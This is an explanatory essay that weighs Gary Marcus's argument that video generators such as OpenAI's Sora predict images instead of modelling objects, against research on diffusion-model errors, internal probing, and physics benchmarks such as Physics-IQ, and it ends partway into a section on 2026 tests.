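# Gary Marcus on world models and video generators such as OpenAI's Sora

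## What Sora was, and two meanings of "world model"

Sora was a program from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that turned a written description into a short video. OpenAI previewed it on 15 February 2024 with a few dozen sample clips and a technical report, and released it as a product later that year. The company has since released Sora 2 and closed the original Sora. The first clips ran for up to a minute and surprised even specialists. Jeong Joon Park, who develops 3D generative models at the University of Michigan, had thought photorealistic video from text was far off. But seven months later Park told Scientific American, in *Everything to Know About OpenAI’s New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora*, that Sora's quality "completely exceeded my expectations".

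In its report, OpenAI proposed that a large enough video generator could become a simulator of the physical world. Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, calls Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, "one of the best-known skeptics" of generative AI. AFP dates his prominence to 2023, when he sat beside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a US Senate hearing. Marcus had argued since 2022 that scale alone would not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, and OpenAI was now presenting Sora as a product of scale.

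### How Sora works

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) outlines the method, which begins with compression. A minute of high-definition video at thirty frames a second contains nearly four billion pixels, far too many to work on directly, so OpenAI trained a network to reduce raw video, in both time and space, to a much smaller array of numbers called a latent representation. A second network, the decoder, learned to turn these arrays back into pixels.

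OpenAI then cuts the compressed video into spacetime patches, small blocks that each cover part of the picture for some stretch of time. Sora processes these patches the way a language model processes tokens, or fragments of words. A still image is a video with one frame, so the same network can train on photographs and on clips of any length or shape.

The network that processes the patches is a diffusion model. During training, OpenAI adds random noise to the patches of a real video and has the network predict the clean originals, with the video's caption as a guide:

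f(noisy patches, caption) ≈ clean patches

The network is also a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, so its calculation for one patch can use information from patches far away in the picture or much later in the clip. To get captions good enough to learn from, OpenAI trained another model to write detailed descriptions of all the training videos. It also used GPT to expand users' short prompts into long ones.

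To make a new video, Sora starts with a grid of pure noise, sized for the desired length and shape. The network removes the noise over many steps, and the decoder converts the result into pixels. This way, Sora can generate all the frames of a clip together instead of one at a time. It could also extend a clip backwards. OpenAI showed three videos with different beginnings that all led to the same ending.

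*Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that OpenAI published no quantitative results, no comparisons with earlier systems and no information about where the training videos came from. Park thought the algorithm was "almost identical to existing methods", but run on more data with larger models. If so, whatever was new in Sora's behaviour came mostly from scale, as OpenAI also maintained.

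### What OpenAI claimed

OpenAI claimed that scaling video generators, which means training larger networks on more data with more computing power, offers "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". OpenAI was predicting where this work would lead, and did not write that Sora was already such a simulator.

In support, OpenAI listed abilities that had emerged in training. As the virtual camera moves and turns, people and scenery move consistently through three-dimensional space. People, animals and objects can persist while hidden from view or after they leave the frame. Simple actions can have lasting effects, such as a painter's strokes that stay on the canvas or the bite marks a man leaves in a burger. When prompts mentioned the video game Minecraft, Sora both rendered the game's world and controlled the player moving through it.

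OpenAI wrote that these abilities emerged "without any explicit inductive biases for 3D, objects, etc." and called them "purely phenomena of scale". An inductive bias is an assumption that designers build into a system before it learns anything, such as a reserved slot in memory for each object in a scene. OpenAI had built in no explicit assumptions of this kind, so if objects persist in Sora's videos, the network learned that regularity from its training videos.

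OpenAI published little evidence for this. It showed samples made from the same prompts and the same starting noise after increasing amounts of training, and they get markedly better. That is good evidence that more computing power gives better-looking video. But OpenAI described its evaluation as qualitative, and the report contains no measurement of object permanence or adherence to any physical law at any scale.

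*Video generation models as world simulators*, OpenAI's technical report on Sora, also lists the model's failures. Sora did not model shattering glass accurately. Eating did not always change the food, although the report includes a bitten burger among its earlier examples of success. Long clips could lose coherence, and objects could appear from nowhere. On the launch page, *Creating video from text*, OpenAI labels some clips "Weakness". In one, extra wolf pups appear as a litter plays, and in another, a plastic chair does not behave as a rigid object.

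The two documents differ on the most important point here, which is whether Sora can keep a subject the same while it is temporarily out of view. On the launch page, OpenAI wrote that it had "solved" this problem because the network has "foresight of many frames at a time". According to the technical report, Sora manages this kind of consistency "often, though not always", which fits the clips better.

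### Marcus's sense: a record of things

OpenAI wrote about "simulators", but Marcus responded in terms of "world models", a term researchers define in different ways. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators, models of how a system changes over time, and models that predict observations and actions together. Two of the meanings matter for this dispute.

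In June 2025 Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, defined world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of entities within some slice of the world. This is the explicit sense of the term. His comparisons make it concrete:

- A database can track a set of people over time, with an address and a telephone number for each.
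- A video game may keep a scene graph, a structured record of what is in the scene, along with maps, the location of each character and the contents of the hero's inventory.
- A wandering ant navigates by dead reckoning, which means adding up the direction and distance of every leg of its walk. After three metres east and four metres north, the running total puts the nest five metres away in a straight line, and the ant can head directly back.

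As the ant example shows, a world model can meet this definition by keeping just one location up to date. Marcus accepts that world models always leave things out and may sometimes be wrong, but he insists that they be stable and trustworthy. In *Sora's Surreal Physics*, from February 2024, the day after the preview, he had already named "stable representations of the enduring entities" as the most central element of a model of the world, together with the capacity to reason over them.

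Marcus's standard example is the physics engine, the software that moves objects in video games. *No, Sora has not “learned physics”* describes a physics engine as taking a list of objects and their locations, computing how they change over time, and letting the user render views of the result. The list exists whether or not anyone renders a view, and a programmer can read it to find where everything is.

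### The predictive sense

Machine-learning researchers more often use "world model" to mean an internal model that predicts how an environment changes and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the term this way and traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed giving a control system an extra module trained to predict its future inputs from past inputs and actions. Later work by David Ha and Schmidhuber made the idea influential in deep learning.

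*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives a precise definition. A world model is any approximation of an environment's transition function with a bounded error. The transition function, P(next state | current state, action), gives the probability of each possible next state. The paper explicitly excludes representations of the current state alone, so a list of where things are would not qualify without some rule for what happens next.

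Their main theorem makes world models in the predictive sense hard to avoid. Take an agent that can pursue goals made of up to n successive sub-goals, and whose chance of success falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query the agent's choices can recover the transition probabilities from them, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

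where P is the true probability. For an event with a 50 percent chance and a flawless agent that can handle 51 sub-goals, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. The method works by offering the agent either-or goals. Its choice reveals which of two outcomes is more likely under its best efforts, and enough such choices pin down the number. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not contain such a model.

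Marcus took up this meaning in the first footnote of his June 2025 essay. He mentions only "a recent paper by DeepMind", but the description fits this one. He calls the work interesting and says it converges to a degree with his own argument. His "intuition", however, is that such functions "will not suffice for AGI", and he says his own use of "world model" is much closer to what a physics engine contains.

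He offers no argument there for the intuition, but it does not conflict with the theorem. The theorem shows that a capable general agent must have a predictive model, but does not establish whether having one is enough. It also does not require a readable record inside the agent, because the recovered model is implicit in the agent's choices.

The two meanings overlap. A physics engine satisfies both, because it keeps a list of entities and has a rule for updating it. The predictive sense doesn't specify what a "state" contains, so the two meanings nearly coincide when the state is a list of objects but can differ widely when it is a picture. Marcus concedes at the end of the footnote that, under a broad enough reading of "state", perhaps any sort of model would count.

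### A ball behind a screen

The content of the state starts to matter with object permanence, a term for both the fact that things continue to exist when hidden and a mind's or system's grasp of that fact. Jean Piaget, who first studied it in infants, thought they acquire it by about age two. Marcus cites later work by developmental psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Renée Baillargeon for the view that children may be born with it and have some command of it by four or five months.

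Suppose a red ball rolls along a table from left to right at 20 centimetres a second. A screen hides the stretch between 30 and 70 centimetres from the start, so the ball disappears at 1.5 seconds and should reappear at 3.5 seconds.

A physics engine stores an entry for the ball, with its position, velocity, size and colour, and another entry for the screen. At each tick it adds velocity × elapsed time to the ball's position. After 2.5 seconds the ball's entry gives its position as 50 centimetres. The screen now blocks the ball from view, so the rendering code draws only the screen, which has no effect on the ball's entry. When the ball emerges it is still red and the same size, because the engine draws it from the same entry. The ball can disappear permanently only if some instruction deletes that entry.

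Now take a predictive system whose state is just the current picture. At 2.5 seconds the picture shows a table and a screen, exactly as it would if there had never been a ball. No function of that picture alone can predict what comes out on the right. (The DeepMind theorem does not meet this difficulty, because Richens and colleagues assume that the agent observes the full state at every step.)

A workable predictor therefore needs some memory of what came before. In Zhu's framework, a network compresses the history of observations and actions into a set of numbers, and the model predicts from those. Training leads the network to keep whatever improves the prediction, in this case the information that something red should appear at the right-hand edge in about a second. This is close to what the engine's entry contains, but the network has no designated place for it and may spread it across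 thousands of numbers. The information may also be reliable for common speeds and short disappearances but not for unusual ones.

Sora, as OpenAI describes it, matches neither design very well. When it generates a whole clip at once, it carries no running state from one moment to the next. It denoises the patches for the right-hand edge at 3.5 seconds together with those for the left-hand edge at 1.5 seconds. Training pushes the network to make them fit, since in real footage a ball that rolls behind something usually comes out again. The ball will probably reappear, but nothing in the method guarantees it. OpenAI's outline of the method doesn't show whether the network computes something like the ball's hidden position along the way. Sora also takes a text prompt, whereas a world model in the DeepMind sense takes an action. In Zhu's scheme, it is closest to passive predictive models, which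 learn regularities from observation alone.

Video generators often fail in cases much like this example. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes a generated video in which a dog runs behind a love seat and loses its collar, and the love seat then becomes a sofa. One remedy researchers have tried is to guide the generator with a continuously updated model of the scene in three dimensions plus time, which restores something like the engine's list.

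A physics engine, a predictor with memory and Sora could all produce the same clip of an ordinary ball moving at an ordinary speed. To tell them apart, a viewer would need to see them make mistakes or handle scenes unlike anything in the training footage.

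## Marcus's case that Sora predicts images, not objects

Marcus made his case in three posts in February 2024. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could use Sora yet, so he worked from the roughly eight minutes of public footage. He called its visual quality spectacular, but argued from errors in the clips that Sora models how images change over time, not "what entities do in the world".

### The errors

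The clip that struck Marcus most shows archaeologists digging a plastic chair out of the desert. A man in a tan shirt walks behind a man in a blue shirt, the camera pans, and the man in the tan shirt has disappeared. Marcus took this as a clear failure of object permanence. In the same clip the chair floats and changes shape, which he cited as a failure of gravity. In another clip, wolf pups appear and disappear as they play. The prompt had asked for five, but as Marcus put it the next day, "there is no database that says how many pups there are". In a third clip, a vehicle at a construction site drives over pipes that seem to lie almost flat, but seconds later the pipes are stacked several feet high.

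His second post was about errors that have little to do with physics. Altman had used Sora to make a video of a monkey playing chess in a park, at the request of the YouTube star MrBeast. The chessboard is seven squares by seven instead of eight by eight, and there are three kings, only one of them on the board. Physics may be hard to learn from video, Marcus argued, but the rules of chess are well known and chess videos are plentiful. He added that the trouble can't lie in tracking change over time, because the board stays the same throughout. He made a similar point about a Sora video of a woman walking down a Tokyo street. About 28 seconds in, she takes two left steps in a row. Either step would look fine alone, but together they break the rule that left and right alternate.

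The chair and the wolf pups are among the clips that OpenAI itself had labelled as weaknesses, with a warning that animals or people can appear spontaneously, "especially in scenes containing many entities". So the dispute is over what the errors mean. Marcus called the failure of object permanence general, and in his third post wrote that people, animals and limbs "routinely wink in and out of existence". But his two main examples can't show how common such failures were, because OpenAI had picked them out as failures and outsiders had no way to generate a fair sample.

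### Why Marcus thought more data would not help

Marcus predicted that many of the errors would be hard to fix because they "don't stem from the data". Presumably no training video shows a chessboard with 49 squares or a man vanishing behind his colleague. He compared the errors to artifacts of lossy compression, in which a system keeps only an approximation of the original and fills in the gaps when reconstructing it.

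Later research on simpler diffusion models supports this account of where errors come from. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024), Aithal, Maini and colleagues trained a model on small pictures that could each contain a triangle, a square and a pentagon, but never two of the same shape. Some of the pictures it generated still had two of the same shape.

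To find out why, they trained another model on plain numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. It sometimes produced numbers in the gaps between clusters. At each denoising step, a diffusion model pushes a sample towards more probable values. Halfway between 1 and 2, the correct push switches abruptly from strongly down to strongly up. The network learned a smooth version of this switch, with only a weak push near the middle, so some samples got stuck there. Aithal and colleagues used the same mechanism to explain why image generators give people extra fingers. As Marcus supposed, the training data contained none of these errors.

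But the same experiments count against his next claim, "More data won't solve that problem." Aithal and colleagues found that the share of stranded samples fell as they added training data. A system learns how to reconstruct things from its data, so more data may well reduce its reconstruction errors. Other changes can help too. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a new training method significantly reduced errors in the number of fingers on generated hands, whereas raising the number of denoising steps from 25 to 100 often failed to correct them.

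Marcus also used the chessboard to argue that Sora lacked neither data nor computing power. The web is full of chess videos, and he took the sharpness of the picture as a sign of immense computing power. The example shows that Sora's training was enough to produce photorealistic texture but not to get the layout of the board right. It doesn't show that more training would fail to fix the layout.

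Marcus was more convincing when he wrote that generative AI offers no way to "encode (and guarantee) constraints" such as "obey the laws of physics". A programmer can write such rules into a physics engine, but a diffusion model like Sora has no equivalent place for them. Its developers can make violations rarer or screen them out afterwards. In tests on artificial data, Aithal and colleagues removed over 95 percent of the impossible samples by discarding those that fluctuated most in the last denoising steps, while keeping 96 percent of the good ones. Such filtering is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that every remaining sample obeys the rules. The remaining errors matter less in film-making, where a bad clip can be thrown away, than in robotics, where a robot that plans its movements with a video generator may not detect a mistake in time.

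### Right in every part and wrong as a whole

According to Marcus, almost every small patch of a flawed Sora video looks correct by itself. He concluded that Sora works out which pixels are likely to be near each other in space and time, without "any global comprehension".

This is very nearly a theorem for one family of image generators. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) studied small diffusion models built from convolutional networks, which calculate each pixel from the pixels around it. They derived what such a model should produce if it denoises every neighbourhood as well as possible without seeing the rest of the picture. The result is a mosaic of patches from different training images, in which each patch agrees with its neighbours. For example, a model trained on one all-black and one all-white picture, with neighbourhoods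 of three pixels by three, will produce a huge variety of black-and-white patterns. These patterns are locally consistent everywhere, but almost none of them resembles either training picture.

Given the same starting noise, the theory predicts the outputs of trained networks picture by picture, with a median r² of about 0.95 for the best networks (1 would be a perfect match). It also predicts the three-legged trousers that some of them generate. Late in the process, each part of the picture depends only on an area less than about five pixels across, so a trouser leg can form on one side regardless of how many legs there are already.

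Sora, as a transformer, can also draw on distant parts of a clip. When Kamb and Ganguli applied their theory to a network with some of this ability, called attention, the median r² fell to 0.77. The network's pictures still had a good deal in common with patchwork, but attention often seemed to organise the mosaic that the theory predicted into a coherent object. So Marcus described a real way for diffusion models to fail, but Sora's design does not limit it to nearby pixels, and the wolf pups do not show that it was failing in this way.

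### Does Sora know "only about pixels"?

Marcus put his view most strongly in his third post, where he wrote that the laws of physics concern objects, but "Sora knows only about pixels and image spaces, not objects."

Marcus's claim about pixels is literally wrong, since Sora works on compressed patches. But the correction does little to weaken his case, because the compressed video is still a kind of picture. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, tested the compressed form that three other video generators use. They tried to train probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell physically possible clips from impossible ones using the compressed video alone, and the probes did no better than chance. Marcus's phrase "image spaces" describes this compressed form fairly well.

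Marcus used the errors in Sora's videos to infer what the network computes from those patches. He argued that the videos violate physics and biology "precisely because Sora is not a physics engine". Raphaël Millière, a philosopher who studies AI, replied that outputs alone cannot show whether a network represents physical properties internally. For example, a network could keep track of a ball's speed and still draw the ball badly.

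The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was less patient, writing in February 2024 that everybody already knew Sora got physics wrong and that Marcus should stop spoiling the fun. He also passed on the point that people rely mostly on "folk physics", or rough rules of thumb, and guessed that human dreams would look far less realistic than Sora's videos if someone could record them. The complaint doesn't address Marcus's argument, but the remark about dreams is a decent counterexample to his inference. People who dream incoherently still have object permanence, so a mind that has a model of the world can produce scenes that violate it. But people can also show when awake that they have such a model, and the claim that Sora has one needs equivalent evidence.

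Realistic output is weak evidence too. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this point about video generators in a comment that the virtual-reality headset maker VIVE quotes on its blog. Any scene has many plausible continuations, and a generator "merely needs to produce *one* sample to succeed". Predicting what a particular action will cause is much harder.

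Since 2024 researchers have begun to study the internal workings of video generators, as Millière's argument gives them reason to do. They have used openly available models instead of Sora, so their results apply to Sora only by analogy. Esmati and colleagues ran three generators in reverse, from real clips back to noise, and recorded the models' internal activity. Probes could use this activity to classify single clips as possible or impossible, with an average accuracy of 81 percent for the best model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They report that this signal is present even in models whose own videos break the same physical laws. If so, errors in a model's videos don't establish that it contains no information about physics.

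In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) looked for specific physical quantities inside three video generators. They used a physics simulator to make 200 videos each of rolling objects, colliding balls and projectiles, so they knew every speed and force exactly. They added noise to the videos, fed them to the generators and trained probes on the internal activity. The probes could read off speed, direction, momentum and the strength of gravity. With the heaviest noise, probes on the input alone did no better than chance, but in some models probes on the internal activity could already recover the basic motion.

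Most of this information was in the patches on and around the moving object. Probes that read only those patches, 1 to 2 percent of the total, did better than probes that read everything. Probes could read speed from a single moment of the compressed video. Since working out a speed takes several frames, the network must gather information across the clip and store the result at the object. The probes also still partly worked when the researchers changed the background or replaced a ball with a can. The stored information is closer to a record of an object than one would expect from Marcus's account.

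This evidence is limited. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) points out that a linear probe measures what a simple readout can extract, not what a network uses. At every step, a diffusion model has an estimate of what the finished clip will look like, and the paper also notes that earlier studies of this kind had not checked whether an equally flexible probe could read the same physics from that estimate. If it could, the probes may have shown only that the model predicts images well, which Marcus never denied. The gravity result is some evidence against this, since probes could not read gravity even from the clean compressed video. But a more flexible probe might have managed it.

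Changing a network's activity is a better test than only reading it. Kneifl and colleagues took the pattern their probe associated with rolling direction, added it to the network's activity, and made the object in the generated video roll the other way. So the network does use something like what the probe detects, at least for direction. They did not show the same for gravity or momentum, and their scenarios tested motion and collisions, not whether the network keeps its record of an object while the object is out of sight.

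The word "only" is therefore too strong for models of this kind. But Marcus's narrower claim still holds: nobody has found a stable list of objects inside a video generator that would stop a sixth wolf pup from appearing.

### Infants and "the John Locke hypothesis"

Marcus had another reason to doubt that training on video would produce such a record. He contrasted Sora with the infants in Spelke and Baillargeon's research, who may have object permanence from birth. Sora, he wrote, "is never really getting it" despite vast amounts of data. He also cited Immanuel Kant, who argued that the mind brings its concepts of space, time and causality to experience instead of deriving them from it.

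In December 2024 OpenAI released a new version of Sora. Marcus read a news report on a review by the YouTuber Marques Brownlee and found the same complaints that Marcus himself had made in February. He declared that the "John Locke hypothesis", that a system can "learn physics purely from sense data", kept failing. Locke, a seventeenth-century English philosopher, compared the newborn mind to blank paper and held that all its contents come from experience.

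This argument conflates what is true of babies with what is possible for machines. Even if infants are born with object permanence, evolution must have produced it somehow, and training could in principle produce it in a network. The developmental evidence can also be read differently. Synthesis AI's blog discusses a chart, from a 2022 paper by LeCun, of what infants know about the physical world at different ages. It takes the chart to show that infants *learn* object permanence and solidity, very early and without anyone teaching them.

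Sora's training is only one way to learn from sense data. In 2025 Garrido and colleagues, whose work is summarised in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, tested video models as psychologists test infants, by checking whether impossible events surprise them more than possible ones. Models trained to predict missing parts of a video in an abstract, learned form showed this surprise, while models that predicted pixels stayed closer to chance. Both kinds learned from video, so the poor results of pixel prediction support Marcus's suspicion that predicting images is a poor way to learn from sense data, but they don't count against all such learning.

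### Build the model in, or learn it?

LeCun shares that suspicion and has made it central to his research. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. At a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined a world model in the predictive sense. He wants machines to create their own abstract models from video, audio and other sensory data.

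His proposed design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns a video into an abstract summary, and another predicts the summary of a missing part from the summary of the rest. Because the system never has to draw the missing part, it can ignore details that nobody could predict, like exactly how each leaf on a tree flutters, and concentrate on how one event leads to another.

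Marcus welcomed the attention to world models but expects the approach to fall short. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he writes that a world model must be full of "explicit, structured, directly retrievable knowledge" about time, space, causality, people, objects and events. He thinks AI needs this knowledge both to reason formally and to avoid making things up. He considers LeCun's JEPA "just another opaque, uninterpretable neural network". His alternative is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or databases. In a December 2025 interview with Marketplace, he argued for systems in which humans directly program some of the rules of the world.

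Marcus has since claimed that LeCun has completely changed his mind about neurosymbolic approaches. In *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, he reports that LeCun joined another company, which "sounds like" a neurosymbolic venture. His evidence is the company's announcement and its resemblance to a blueprint Marcus published in 2020. This is weak evidence of what LeCun believes, and the models LeCun described at Brown were ones that machines create for themselves.

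The two men's remedies would keep track of the five wolf pups differently. A system of the kind Marcus wants would have an entry for each pup, and a rule could forbid a sixth unless another pup walked into view. Someone could also inspect the record to check it. A JEPA-style system would retain the number of pups if that helped it predict what came next, which seems likely for two pups and less certain for a tumbling litter. It wouldn't be guaranteed to retain the number, and there would be no obvious place to look it up.

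In a video game, a programmer supplies the entries in the explicit record. A system given only a video would have to pick out five similar grey animals and keep track of which is which after they have rolled over one another. Marcus said in May 2026 that acquiring explicit representations from data is the hard part. Neural networks are the best tools available for turning video into descriptions of objects, so the reliability of his explicit record would depend on how well a neural network had filled it in.

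## How video generators have done on tests of physics

OpenAI kept scaling, and in September 2025 it released Sora 2, which generates sound as well as video. The best evidence for scaling in OpenAI's announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), is a missed basketball shot. OpenAI writes that earlier generators would "deform reality" to satisfy a prompt, so after a miss the ball might teleport to the hoop, whereas in Sora 2 it rebounds off the backboard. Since the prompt makes a successful shot more likely, a rebound suggests that the ball's path influenced the outcome more than the prompt did.

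OpenAI also observed that Sora 2's errors often look like "mistakes of the internal agent that Sora 2 is implicitly modeling". A gymnast who stumbles on landing makes that kind of mistake, since gravity still works in the scene, whereas a man vanishing behind his colleague, as in the 2024 clip, is an error in the simulated world itself. OpenAI admitted that Sora 2 "makes plenty of mistakes" but took the model as validation that further scaling would bring the company closer to simulating reality.

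However, the announcement includes clips but no measurements. Basketball footage contains many missed shots that rebound, so Sora 2 may have learned how balls bounce, or only how missed shots usually look.

### What Veo 3 could do without special training

Google DeepMind tested its own generator, Veo 3, in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave it a picture and an instruction for each of 62 tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. They generated twelve clips per task and judged for themselves how many succeeded.

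A glass sphere rolling through a room showed the room upside down, as a real one would, in 11 of the 12 clips. A rock dropped into water behaved correctly in 10 and a bottle cap in 7. Objects fell convincingly in half the clips, whether the prompt set the scene on Earth or the Moon.

Some of the tasks come close to the errors Marcus had listed. In all twelve clips of one task, the camera zoomed in on a person at a window and then back out to the original scene. In another, robot hands threw a ball out of the frame and caught it on its way down, again twelve times out of twelve. (The prompt described the ball's return, so this is weaker evidence of object permanence than it looks.)

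Wiedemer and colleagues also had Veo 3 line up all the animals in pictures of one to nine animals. Given ten attempts per picture, it produced the right number at least once for up to 93 percent of the pictures. Ten random guesses between one and nine would include the right number 69 percent of the time, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that Veo 3 avoids errors like the surplus wolf pups.

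The clearest sign of progress came from mazes, where a dot had to reach a goal without crossing a wall. With ten attempts at each five-by-five maze, Veo 3 solved 78 percent, compared with 14 percent for Veo 2, which is about half a year older. Marcus had complained that Sora broke even the well-known rules of chess, but on this test Veo got much better at following a simple rule within one product generation.

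Veo 3 also failed in ways that Marcus would recognise. A falling glass landed without breaking and then righted itself. Two colliding objects paused on impact, and then an invisible force pushed them together. A golf ball passed through a vase neck too narrow for it, and a sliding puzzle gained new pieces.

Wiedemer and colleagues treat their success rates as a lower bound, because Veo 3 may have abilities that only a better prompt would reveal. On a symmetry task, changing only the wording of the prompt shifted the success rate by 40 to 64 percentage points. This is a fair point about what Veo 3 can do, but Marcus was asking for guarantees, and a physics engine would get the bottle cap right in all twelve attempts.

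They ran no quantitative tests of physics, saying that recent benchmarks covered it well. Marcus, Baillargeon and others wrote one of the cited benchmarks in 2022.

### Fast balls and slow balls

Outsiders don't know what footage went into Sora or Veo, so they can't easily tell whether a model has learned a physical law or memorised a pattern. Kang, Yue and colleagues avoided this problem in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2025, first released in November 2024) by making all the footage themselves. They simulated simple coloured shapes moving, falling and colliding in two dimensions, and trained diffusion models of Sora's general design on up to three million clips. Each model received the first three frames of a new clip, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest.

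When the speeds and sizes were within the range of the training clips, scaling worked almost perfectly. For a ball moving at constant speed, the average error in its speed fell from 0.022 to 0.012 as the model and the data grew, and the measuring method alone accounts for 0.010. In the out-of-distribution test, which used speeds and sizes outside that range, the error was 0.427 even with three million clips, about 35 times higher. Neither more data nor larger models reliably reduced it.

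An example from the project page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, shows what went wrong. Suppose a model has trained only on balls that move from left to right at speeds between 2.5 and 4. It now gets three frames of a ball moving right at a speed of 1. The law it needs could hardly be simpler:

next position = current position + speed × time step

A system that had learned this rule would keep the ball moving at a speed of 1. In the generated videos, slow balls sped up towards the high speeds of the training clips.

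Kang and colleagues then added mirror images of the training clips, so the model also saw fast balls moving left. After this change, some of the slow balls reversed direction immediately after the third frame. A slow ball barely moves in three frames, which may be why a clip of a ball moving left could be a close match. Kang and colleagues concluded that outside its training range the model relies on "case-based imitation", copying the most similar clips it has seen.

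To find out what made clips similar, Kang and colleagues tested features in pairs. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square, keeping the colour but changing the shape. Another model, trained on slow red balls and fast blue ones, kept a slow blue ball's colour but raised its speed. Across all the pairs, the features ranked in the order colour, size, speed, shape, with size only narrowly ahead of speed. They suggest that the low rank of shape may explain why video generators struggle to keep shapes constant, as Sora did with its plastic chair.

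Other results from the same study are more favorable to scaling. In collisions, the models did well on combinations of speeds missing from their training data, even when the gap was large, as long as there were examples on all sides of it. With a single ball at constant speed, they mostly filled small gaps correctly but not wide ones. In scenes with more objects, Kang and colleagues found that the share of clips of new object combinations that looked physically implausible fell from 67 percent to 10 percent as the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60. Marcus's prediction that more data would not help therefore held for unfamiliar speeds but not for new combinations of familiar objects.

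This may matter less for a commercial generator, whose training range probably includes most everyday speeds and sizes. These models were also small, with under half a billion parameters, and learned a toy world from scratch. But *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) reports a similar weakness in OpenSora, an openly available generator, after further training on simulated motion. When drops were higher, throws faster and ramps steeper than in training, its error in acceleration nearly doubled.

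The same paper tests a remedy, rewarding the generator during training when the motion in its clips fits Newton's laws. This reduced errors both inside and outside the training range. The method is a compromise between the two camps. People supply the law, but the generator still has no physics engine, and nothing guarantees that any particular clip will fit the law.

### Physics-IQ

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models learn physical principles from watching videos?*, filmed real objects instead. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, has 396 videos of 66 scenarios, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck standing in the middle. They filmed every scenario twice from each of three angles. A generator receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a written description, and must produce the next five seconds.

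Three of the four measures compare where things move. Each is an overlap: the area where both the real and the generated video show movement, divided by the area where either does. The first ignores timing, the second compares the videos frame by frame, and the third takes account of how much movement there is at each spot. The fourth measure is the average squared difference between pixels. Since even two real takes of the same event differ slightly, Motamed and colleagues use the second take to set the standard:

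score = average of (overlap with the real video ÷ overlap between the two real takes) − excess pixel error

On the first measure, for example, Sora's overlap was 0.142 and the overlap between the two real takes was 0.645, so Sora reached 22 percent of the attainable overlap. The total is scaled so that a second real take would score 100.

| Generator | Input | Physics-IQ score |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet | several frames | 24.1 |
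| Runway Gen 3 | one frame | 18.4 |
| Lumiere | several frames | 18.2 |
| VideoPoet | one frame | 18.0 |
| Lumiere | one frame | 17.1 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | one frame | 13.5 |
| Pika 1.0 | one frame | 9.5 |
| Sora | one frame | 8.7 |

Sora scored lowest on physical accuracy but produced the most realistic footage. Motamed and colleagues showed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an AI model that can take video as input, pairs of real and generated clips and asked it to pick out the generated one. It was right 55.6 percent of the time for Sora, where guessing would give 50 percent, and 74.8 percent for Runway, the next most realistic. Across all eight entries, they found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy. With so few entries, only a very strong correlation would have been significant, but Sora's results show that a model can produce convincing footage and still make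 poor predictions.

Sora's score of 8.7 probably makes its physics look worse than it was. Sora often cut to a different shot although the prompt called for a fixed camera, and a cut ruins the score however accurate the physics is. Motamed and colleagues expected a later version to do substantially better if it followed that instruction. Other failures are harder to excuse, such as a Runway clip in which someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water and a candle appears from nowhere and catches fire.

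### Scores in 2026

Newer generators do better on the same test. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them. With the original prompts and scoring, Wan 2.2 scored highest, at 35.4, nearly twice the 18.4 of the best single-frame entry in the first round.

Sora 2's results show that a score on this test may have little to do with physics. In October 2025, soon after its release, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in a single run, almost five times the original Sora's score. In April 2026 it scored 12.7 on the same test. Better prompts doubled that to 25.3, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two tests, but camera movement probably explains a good part of the difference between the October and April scores.

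Rädsch and colleagues also found that about a third of the benchmark's prompts were unclear and that some contradicted the video. After they corrected the prompts, removed irrelevant movement from the reference videos and gave every video equal weight, scores ranged from 25.3 to 34.8, with Sora 2 at 26.5. In July LingBot-Video's developers reported 40.4 for their own model and 39.5 for Nvidia's Cosmos 3, in *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026). Both scores are far below 100, although the benchmark also penalises clips that show a different but physically possible outcome. Some developers now optimise for this benchmark, which may explain part of the gains.

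In October 2026, Gao, Liu and colleagues measured the physics more directly in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*. They gave eight generators the same opening picture and instructions for each of 40 experiments. Software then extracted positions, angles or timings from the 1,280 resulting clips and compared them with the relevant law. Physics makes up 85 percent of the score and coherence the other 15 percent, but the physics counts only if the clip first passes the coherence check.

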